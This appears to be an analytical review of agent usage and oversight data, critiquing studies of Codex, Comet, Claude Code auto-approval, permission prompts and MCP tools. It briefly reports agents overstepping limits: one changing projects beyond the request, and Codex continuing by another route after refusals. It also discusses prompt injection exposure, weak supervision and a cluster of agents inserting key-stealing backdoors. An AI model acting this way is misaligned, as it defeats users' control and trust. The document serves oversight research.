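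Part of this rise could come from people using Codex more often. If one request in 100 is an eight-hour job, someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. The share of users who send such a job can rise a lot while the mix of requests stays the same. The figures also describe what people asked Codex to do, and it may have failed at some of those tasks.

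The time estimates are also rough. The researchers tested them on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found that they had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This shows that the model can tell easy problems from hard ones, but short, self-contained puzzles are a weak test of whether it can tell when a task in a company's code would take a full day.

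In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two turns overlap for more than 30 seconds, and most of the rest never had more than two running at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one turn at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

The heaviest 1% of OpenAI users ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day, or about three agents working around the clock. The median employee ran 2.5 hours. A person running several agents at once has less time to check each one, so supervision may be weakest among the heaviest users.

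Users also give Codex ready-made instructions, which OpenAI calls skills. The share of weekly users who invoked one rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. Skills save people from explaining a job every time. Teams can share them, and plugins can bundle them with connections to outside services, so a faulty or malicious skill can affect everyone who installs it.

Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's workers as an example of what use may look like when there are few barriers to it. These workers have no usage limits, they know the models well, and the company trained them to use Codex across their work. Other firms may never reach the same level of use. At OpenAI, Codex's share of output tokens in functions such as legal and recruiting rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month, fast enough that an annual survey could easily miss the change.

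### What people ask a browser agent to do

Codex began as a coding tool, so its logs are bound to contain a lot of code. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and use connected services such as email. Yang, Yonack and colleagues studied its desktop users from July 9 to October 22, 2025. Their data covered millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. They classified every agentic query from a random sample of 100,000 agent users.

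The paper counts a query as agentic only if the agent takes control of the browser or acts on an outside application, so a web search alone doesn't qualify. Of the agentic queries, 36% concerned productivity, 21% learning and research, 16% media and entertainment, and 10% shopping. Computer programming made up only 3.7%, although people in digital technology jobs sent about 30% of the queries. Programmers evidently use a browser agent for much the same things as other people do. Personal use accounted for 55% of queries.

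Most of the common tasks involve finding or summarising something, or helping with coursework. The tasks that could do immediate damage are rarer:

| What the user asked for | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Manage settings or profiles | 4.33% |
| Register for or log in to accounts | 2.32% |
| Complete job applications | 2.31% |
| Delete emails or unsubscribe | 1.75% |
| Send social media or text messages | 1.39% |
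| Send emails | 0.55% |
| Buy services | 0.21% |
| Buy or sell stocks | 0.18% |

As explained earlier, the shares for rare labels are the least certain. Even if they are correct, they understate exposure to prompt injection, because an agent that only summarises an inbox still reads text written by strangers. About 11% of agentic queries took place in email services, roughly 20 times the share that asked the agent to send an email.

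Comet had few safeguards against this when Staufer and colleagues examined it for their index. Once started, it kept working on its own, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet.

The sample leaves out some of the use most relevant to security. It excludes business and government customers, private browsing and people who opted out of having their data kept for training. It also excludes queries that triggered more than one browser-control session or call to a connected service. The researchers call these cases rare and removed them to keep the user's intent clear. But attacks that steal data from one service and send it through another depend on the agent using more than one service.

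People who had access to Comet from the first day were 4.3% of users but sent 18.9% of agentic queries, so the mix of tasks could change as Comet reaches a wider public.

### Longer runs with Perplexity's Computer

Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, does longer jobs, mostly researching topics and producing documents and other files. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the company's ordinary search product, using logs from February 27 to May 27, 2026. In 10,000 pairs of sessions where the same user sent nearly the same opening request to both, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The comparison therefore leaves out jobs that people would give only to an agent.

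Yang's blog post *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, which shares the paper's title, reports that Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions, while only 7.9% of sessions called an outside service through a connector. At least two-thirds of the sessions with an approval prompt therefore contained no such call, so either users refused or the prompts concerned something else. Sessions that used connectors made 15 calls on average. An attacker who hijacked one of these sessions would have several services to work with.

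Users stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions and Search in 3.4%. Yang takes this as a sign that people largely trust Computer to finish. Another explanation is that they start a job and then do something else, since few people watch a screen for 26 minutes. In that case, they can't stop mistakes because they don't see them.

Yang and colleagues' headline estimate, that Computer cuts the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, has a similar gap. The 36 minutes appear to be 26 minutes of machine work plus ten minutes of human oversight, and the ten minutes are an assumption. Computer would still save time if oversight took much longer, so the assumption barely weakens the economic argument, but it isn't evidence that people spend ten minutes checking the agent's work.

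### Traffic across many models

OpenRouter's records cover models from many companies, including openly released ones, because it is a marketplace where developers can use all of them. Stein cites its 2025 report on 100 trillion tokens, which put programming at 58% of tokens, and concludes that most developers on the platform use agents for programming.

The figure doesn't establish that conclusion. Coding jobs can involve long files and many steps, so a minority of developers could generate most of the tokens. It also isn't clear how much of the traffic comes from agents, since Yang, Yonack and colleagues describe the same report as a study of chatbot use. The gap between 58% here and 3.7% on Comet is less surprising given that OpenRouter serves people who write software, while Comet serves people who browse the web.

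### Use that these logs miss

OpenAI's and Perplexity's studies, and Anthropic's study of tool calls and Claude Code sessions, each cover only the company's own customers. They don't cover people who use agent products from Google, Microsoft or Chinese companies. Adding the companies' totals together wouldn't solve this, even if they published them, because some activity would be counted twice. For example, a request sent through OpenRouter to an OpenAI model is recorded by both companies.

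The people who analyse the logs also depend on the companies that own them. OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the Codex study. Everyone who wrote the Comet study works for Perplexity except the lead author, who is at Harvard. This doesn't make the results wrong, and both papers describe many of their own weaknesses. But outsiders can't draw another sample or run a different classifier on the same logs.

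Companies also choose which numbers to release. Perplexity removed the absolute figures from its growth charts, and OpenAI gives growth in Codex users only as a multiple. Readers can't work out exposure from percentages without knowing the total number of queries. If 0.55% of agentic queries are requests for an email, that is 55,000 requests out of ten million queries, or 550,000 out of 100 million.

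AI companies' usage logs don't cover some agents, because users can download an open model and run it on their own computers without the developer receiving any record of its use. Firms with very sensitive data have a good reason to do this, and so do criminals who don't want a provider to notice them.

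## Judging how risky agents' actions are and who supervises them

Usage logs can show what people ask agents to do, but expected harm also depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone is in a position to stop it. Anthropic tried to estimate both in its February 2026 study. It scored individual actions by agents that other companies have built on Claude. Separately, it measured how long Claude Code works alone in a session, how often users let it act without approval and how often they interrupt it.

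### Scoring almost a million tool calls

The first half began with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. For each call, Claude read the developer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, then estimated the field of work, the task's complexity and whether a person was involved. It could also answer that it couldn't tell. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading customers' data, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

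Claude also gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a score of 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters with the highest averages for risk or autonomy:

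| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Gaining extra privileges and stealing credentials in security exercises | 3.3 | 8.3 |
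| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

The vast majority of actions scored low on risk, while autonomy varied much more. Few clusters scored high on both.

The risk score is closest to the loss term in the formula for expected harm, because it rates how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. But the score has no unit, and Claude assigned it using general judgement instead of fixed criteria for each level. Anthropic considers the scores more meaningful for comparing actions than for interpreting a single action. A score of 6 doesn't necessarily mean twice the loss of a score of 3, so multiplying scores by numbers of calls wouldn't give a total loss.

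Averaging can also hide the riskiest actions. If nine in ten calls in a cluster score 1 and the tenth scores 10, the average is 1.9, lower than the average for cryptocurrency trading. Scoring each call on its own also leaves out what an agent might do next if a stranger's message hijacks it, which may help explain why the email cluster scores only 1.7.

### Tests that look like attacks, and uses that disappear

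The cluster with the highest risk score is about stealing API keys, the secret codes that let software use a service. Much of it is probably security testing, which Anthropic can't separate from live use.

Real and test actions are hard to tell apart because Anthropic's servers receive only the text that passes to and from the model. The model requests a tool call, and the customer's software decides what happens next. A real payment tool contacts a bank, while a test version may just return a message that the payment went through. If the test is realistic, Anthropic sees the same kind of text in both cases. For the same reason, Anthropic can't tell whether anyone's money moved in the cryptocurrency cluster.

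Tests therefore make the risky clusters look larger than the real activity behind them. Anthropic's privacy rule, which is similar to OpenAI's, has the opposite effect because it removes every cluster with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers. Suppose one bank runs an agent that approves transfers, and 5,000 of its calls are in the sample. If no other customer does anything similar, the rule removes the cluster, however large the transfers are. It could also remove specialised work in a hospital or a power company.

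The absence of a dangerous use from the published clusters is therefore no evidence that nobody has deployed an agent for it. The rule may also be one reason so few clusters combine high risk with high autonomy.

### Safeguards and people behind the calls

Anthropic also published three percentages for the tool calls in its sample:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
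- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

The 80% includes every call with at least one safeguard of any kind. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard, but limiting an agent to one folder doesn't stop it from sending the folder's contents to the wrong person.

The 73% estimate for human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. This could happen with an agent that moderates an online forum, because its records are full of messages written by people even if nobody is directing it. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the true share would be about 66%. Anthropic calls its estimates an upper bound, though one footnote gives 80% as the upper bound for direct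 human oversight. That number matches the figure for safeguards, so Anthropic may have confused the two in the footnote.

The 73% figure may also be too low as a measure of all human involvement, because Anthropic can't see reviews that happen elsewhere. For example, a model might draft a refund that a clerk later approves in a separate program, and Anthropic would see only the draft. So 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the text around a call.

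Human involvement is also less common on harder tasks. Anthropic found it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. One explanation Anthropic suggests is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Another is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

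The 0.8% depends on information that Claude often lacks. For example, deleting a database is reversible only if the company has a recent backup. The three percentages also don't measure how often a person supervises the irreversible actions.

### Half of the calls from a tenth of the deployments

Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the tool calls. The other fields, which included business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each made up no more than a few percent. The technology news site The Decoder reported this under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

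The study doesn't support the second half of that headline. Suppose there are 100 deployments, of which ten write code and make 900 calls each, while the other 90 do other work and make 100 calls each:

coding: 10 × 900 = 9,000 calls

everything else: 90 × 100 = 9,000 calls

Coding accounts for 50% of the calls but only 10% of the deployments. More generally, if half of all calls are for coding and the average coding deployment makes *k* times as many calls as the average other deployment, coding is 1/(1 + *k*) of deployments. That is 25% if *k* is 3 and 10% if *k* is 9. *k* can't be estimated from Anthropic's data, because the sample consists of single calls.

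Coding agents make a lot of calls. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that one prompt in Claude Code leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100.

The same weighting affects the figures for supervision. Suppose people are involved in 90% of the coding calls in the example and 50% of the others. A random sample of calls would put human involvement at 70%, but the average across deployments would be 54%, because most deployments do the less supervised work. If people instead supervised coding less closely than other work, the sample would understate supervision in the average deployment.

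Anthropic gives a margin of error of less than half a percentage point for each field's share of calls. That margin covers only sampling error, and a larger sample would still be weighted by number of calls. Counting calls is a reasonable starting point for measuring exposure, but a poor guide to how many hospitals or banks use an agent.

### Longer runs in Claude Code

Anthropic can measure the length of each Claude Code turn, which is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months of the study. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

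Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when it released new models. It takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more limited work tasks.

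Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, going from an average of 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less attention, because people have less to correct if the agent is making fewer mistakes.

The length of a turn is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that splits a job among several copies of itself can do more in less time. Turn length also includes time spent waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code by a company that sells software analytics, describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

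By late April 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn in Jellyfish's data lasted around 90 minutes. Jellyfish's customers are companies and it defines a turn differently from Anthropic, so this doesn't show that the longest turns have doubled since January.

Jellyfish Research also reports that human supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of the shortest nine-tenths. But the way Jellyfish measures supervision makes a gap almost inevitable. It counts the share of time the user is actively involved, and treats 30% or less as low. A user who types for one minute and then waits one minute for the agent is involved half the time. If the agent works for 99 minutes instead, the share is 1%, even if the user watches the screen throughout. The data also don't show whether an involved user was stopping the agent or giving it more information.

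### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Anthropic found that, among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

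Anthropic thinks users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In its view, new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. But supervision may instead get weaker. People may tire of the prompts, turn them off and then catch only some of the actions they would have refused. Auto-approval and interruptions would rise together in either case.

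The higher rate of interruptions is weaker evidence of careful monitoring than it seems. Without approval prompts, interrupting is the main way users can stop an action, so some interruptions may replace refusals. The study doesn't report how often users refuse actions.

The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and experienced users may give the agent longer jobs. In a hypothetical example, new users interrupt five of every 100 turns and each turn contains five actions, so they interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt nine of every 100 turns but each turn contains 15 actions, they interrupt 0.6 times per 100 actions.

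Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason for interrupting. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the user interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. These users were mostly trying to get a good result. None of the common reasons was about security, though some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous command.

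Differences between users could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who signed up in late September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle whether supervision changes form or gets weaker:

- Refusals and interruptions per action, for the same people doing similar tasks before and after they turn on auto-approval. If people have moved to monitoring, the combined rate should hold up.
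- Tests in which researchers plant harmless but clearly wrong actions in real sessions and count how many the user catches.
- The time between a bad action and the interruption. Someone who notices a leaked password ten seconds later has been paying attention but hasn't prevented the leak.
- The number of harmful actions that people discover afterwards, with and without auto-approval.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 11% of these stops, it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Stopping to ask probably helps more with mistakes than with attacks, since a prompt injection can tell the model not to ask.

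The June report by Anthropic also measures who is in control, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People usually delegate work so that they don't have to decide how to do it, but many security decisions are about how to do something. For example, a user who asks for a chart may not have thought about which software package the agent will install to draw it.

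Outside researchers have begun to get access to records like these. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude's chat product or Claude Code. The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules. The pilot didn't include the API calls behind the risk scores, so the labels for those calls still come only from Anthropic.

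### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic's figures measure how often people turn off permission requests but not how well they answer the ones they receive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures probably overstate how careful respondents are, since few people like to describe themselves as careless. One interviewee who had a few hours to deliver some work said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it.

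Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. This rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without thinking, because it depends on what the agent asks for. The quality of supervision depends on how many dangerous requests users approve, which the rate doesn't measure. If 93 of 100 requests are harmless and a user refuses only the other seven, the supervision is perfect. A user who approved those seven dangerous requests and refused seven harmless ones would have the same approval rate.

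Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automatic review by a model, and rules that users wrote in advance. The rules blocked the fewest actions that went too far. When participants could set a rule in advance, they mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. A human then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Participants may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they had less to lose in a simulation. Still, if approval catches so little, experienced users may not lose much protection when they turn it off.

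People are more careful with some agent requests than with others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 98.1% are more comfortable with read-only access. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% would never give it email or other personal information. Some users of Perplexity's Comet browser are much less strict, since about 11% of its agentic queries took place in email services. The programmers surveyed may know more about the risks than ordinary browser users, or they may be stricter in a survey than in practice.

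For data theft, more caution about writing than reading can be a mistake, since even a read-only agent can leak what it has read.

Answering an agent's requests carefully also doesn't guarantee that it stays within what the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several of Codex's requests, and it then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

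### When software does the approving

One response to tired users is to have software decide which actions a person must review. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, the agent can edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control. A classifier model decides whether the agent may run shell commands, make web requests or call outside tools.

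Some commands are hard to judge in isolation. Running a script, for example, may be safe or destructive depending on what the script contains. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, therefore lets its classifier open and search files before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often try something else without involving the user. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

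That is a big reduction in effort, but a low rate of interruptions doesn't measure safety, since a classifier that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Cursor would also need to know how many harmful actions its classifier lets through, and how often a blocked agent switches to a safe alternative rather than another way of doing the same harm.

Automatic review also makes figures on auto-approval harder to interpret. A session with no checks and one in which a classifier examines each shell command both run without the user's approval, but they carry different risks. Future studies will need to count them separately.

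Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended either to ask the user for approval constantly or to use an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see into or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT controls in agent mode.

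They also reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set their own permissions. Many aimed for little user effort, precisely defined rules, or enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, but none fully achieved all three. For example, a system that guesses permissions from the user's request saves effort but can guess wrong, while few people will want to write the exact rules that would make it more predictable.

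### What agent products allow

How much people can supervise an agent also depends on what the product lets them do. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 products in their index, using what was public on December 31, 2025. Authors specialised by topic, and at least one other author checked each entry. They gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four developers offered substantive comments. The researchers explored some products through accounts and demonstrations but didn't test how the agents behaved. The index therefore records what companies disclose, and a product may have safeguards that its maker hasn't described.

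The researchers compared autonomy using the Knight First Amendment Institute's five levels, which depend on the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at level 1, is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, and only observes at level 5. For each product, the right-hand column counts the safety entries, out of eight, for which the researchers found no public information.

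| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Safety entries with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 during design, often 3–5 in operation | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The most autonomous kinds of product therefore disclose the least about safety. There are only five browser agents, so their percentage could change a lot if one or two companies published more. The pattern still makes risk harder to judge, because a user who only observes an agent relies more on the product's own safeguards.

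The typical levels hide big differences within products. An agent may answer a question at level 1 and then carry out research at level 3 or above in the same chat window. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request will make the agent act on the outside world.

For business workflow agents, most of the human control comes before the agent starts work. An employee designs the workflow, chooses the tools and sets the limits, and a new email or a database change can then start the agent. If the trigger is an incoming email, an outsider can decide both when the agent runs and what it reads first. In six of the 30 products, automatically triggered agents can run without any human involvement during the task. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without it. Breeze agents work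 mainly with the company's own databases and tools, which limits the harm they can do outside the company.

Stopping an agent can be difficult too. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent for 20 products, but found none for four that run autonomously, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once. A company that suspects an attack on one agent may hesitate to stop it because doing so would also halt legitimate work.

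Companies rarely publish tests of the whole agent. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system and its safety tests. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) For most of the other products, developers rely on tests of the underlying model, if they publish any. Those tests can't show how the model behaves with a particular set of tools, stored memories and approval rules. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and found evidence of outside testing for only three. Nine products had published scores for task performance.

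## Counting the tools that agents are given

Many of the tools agents can use are public. Since an agent can act only through its tools, published tools are evidence of what agents may do, even when outsiders cannot see what they have done. Stein uses the term "action space" for the set of actions an agent's tools allow.

Public payment tools appeared early, as the Google Calendar server did. A tool for using a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet was on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website around the middle of the year, but such wallets did not yet appear in surveys of financial firms when Stein wrote. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England to use this kind of monitoring to spot new uses of agents in finance.

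### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or instructions, and added servers from Smithery, a commercial directory. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), then had Claude check that each remaining project was an MCP server. Stein also excluded servers that didn't describe their tools clearly. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine each.

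Other reasonable filters give very different totals. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 148,919 distinct GitHub projects related to MCP in June 2026. To exclude toys and experiments, they required recent activity, some code, and at least one of the following: three stars, three contributors or 50 saved changes. This left 33,319 projects. Requiring all three thresholds would have left only 3,703. Their count includes projects that use MCP servers as well as the servers themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with Stein's.

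Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) studied a much broader set of servers in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected listings from 17 marketplaces, found 124,267 distinct servers and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code. They included servers without stars, and by reading the code they found tools that project descriptions leave out.

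Many of these tools do the same thing. Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail. They managed to sort 953,172 tools into 58,915 capabilities, or about 16 tools per capability. A tenfold increase in the number of tools therefore doesn't mean that agents can do ten times as many things. Banning one dangerous tool may also achieve little, because an agent's owner can often install another that does the same job.

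Some published servers don't run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a registry and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the exchange of messages that opens every MCP session, and 37.5% never started. Stein's study required servers to have at least one star, which probably removed many dead projects, but it didn't test whether the remaining servers worked.

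### Sorting tools by what they do

Stein sorted the tools into three types, using a classification from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read or fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it or help the agent plan, and action tools change something outside the agent. Stein also separated narrow tools, which work in one limited setting such as a single company's service, from general ones, which work in open settings such as the web.

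| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General | Search the internet | Check whether any website is accessible to disabled users | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

Claude assigned these labels and also matched each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET describes 18,796 tasks, too many for a model to process at once, so Claude first chose one of 12 broad fields, then a smaller group within it, and finally a single task.

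To check the labels, Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning, who each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much the people agreed with each other. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Label | Matches between people and Claude | Agreement among people (kappa) |
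|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad field of work, for a whole server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or general | 72% | 0.3 |
| Level of payment ability | 83% | 0.42 |

The agreement percentages are inflated when one label is very common. Claude labelled 68% of servers as software work, so a person who answered "software" every time would match it about 68% of the time. The problem is worse for narrow and general tools. About 21% of published servers have the general label, so someone who always answered "narrow" would match Claude about 79% of the time, more often than the validators did.

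The labels for perception, reasoning and action are therefore the most reliable of these. The line between narrow and general is much less clear, although the most popular general servers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a web browser, are easy to classify.

### More tools that act, and more installations of them

Perception tools, which read information, still make up 51% of the tools in Stein's collection, and action tools make up 36%. The split is very different when measured by downloads. Stein took monthly download figures from NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries where programmers get JavaScript and Python packages.

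| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI authorship | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Among servers published by registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose even more, from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes most of the overall shift to tools for controlling browsers and computers.

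A few servers can cause a shift like this. The 13 most popular servers on NPM account for 79.3% of downloads there, and the top 13 on PyPI for 42.9%. Suppose one browser server, whose tools all take actions, grows from 10% of downloads to 50%, while action tools stay at 20% of all other downloads. The overall share of action tools then rises from 28% to 60%, about as much as in Stein's data. Stein's figures are good evidence that people installed more tools that can act, but weaker evidence of a change across many kinds of work.

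Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

Tang and colleagues report almost the opposite, with 85% of the tools they sorted serving fields other than software development. Much of this difference probably comes from the categories. Stein's largest category covers designing, building and maintaining IT systems. Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure (11.3% of tools), artificial intelligence, the web and data. Stein would probably count many of the tools in these categories as IT work. Tang and colleagues also include many servers that Stein's filters would remove. Their claim that MCP has "outgrown" software development needs evidence from more than one date. Neither study's count of published tools measures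 how much the tools are used.

The last row of the table matters because AI-written tools can appear faster than people can review them. Stein looked for traces that coding agents leave in a project during its first month, such as a note naming Claude Code as co-author. This method misses code copied from a chatbot, so the true share of AI-written tools is probably higher.

### Servers that handle payments

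The number of servers with payment tools seems to have grown roughly in line with public tools overall. Between January 2025 and February 2026, it grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold. These servers now make up about 8% of the servers in Stein's data.

It is also unclear how many of the 1,578 can actually move money. Claude rated payment servers on a scale with four levels:

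1. The server only shows information, such as past payments.
2. It creates a payment link or request.
3. It pays through another company's service, such as Stripe or PayPal.
4. It makes the payment directly, for example with cryptocurrency.

Stein's text describes the 1,578 as servers that can execute payments, which would mean levels 3 and 4. The chart caption says they have "any tools for payments", which could include servers that only display an invoice. An attacker who hijacks an agent with a level 1 tool can learn about someone's finances but can't take their money. The count also doesn't measure how often agents make payments.

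### Measuring how much is at stake

To find out whether action tools serve work in which mistakes have serious consequences, Stein gave each tool the score of the occupation it supports. The scores come from an O\*NET survey that asks workers, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Stein classed scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern would predict.

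This is a weak measure because it scores the job rather than the tool. A hospital doctor makes life-and-death decisions, but the medical tools in the collection do things like process images rather than authorise prescriptions. The score can also be too low. A tool that deletes databases would get the middling score of a systems administrator, whether it deletes a test copy or the only record of a million customers. The survey also doesn't cover whether anyone can undo the decision or whether outsiders can influence it.

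The score also depends on matching each tool to the right task, and the labels for this are the least reliable. At the more detailed levels of the classification, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed less than 70% of the time. Many tools, such as those for sending email, don't belong to any one occupation.

Even if the scores were accurate, they would be a poor guide to where tools are concentrated. Stein's curve relating an occupation's stakes to its number of action tools explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations. Stein left the numbers off the chart's stakes axis because their absolute values are "meaningless and imprecise". The results are a reasonable basis for looking more closely at finance, but they can't be used as the loss term in an estimate of expected harm.

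### An install is not a call

Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download figures, and these servers contain 42,498 of the 177,436 tools. The figures leave out servers that run on someone else's computer, which users can connect to without installing anything. They also leave out ready-made connectors in products like Claude's chat application, and copies of servers that companies keep on their own systems. Tools that a firm writes for itself and never publishes, such as a bank's internal tool for approving transfers, would not appear anywhere in the data.

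A download happens each time a person or program installs a server. If a coding agent starts each job on a fresh virtual machine and installs the same server every time, 100 jobs produce 100 downloads. Someone who installs an email server once and uses it daily for a year produces one. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

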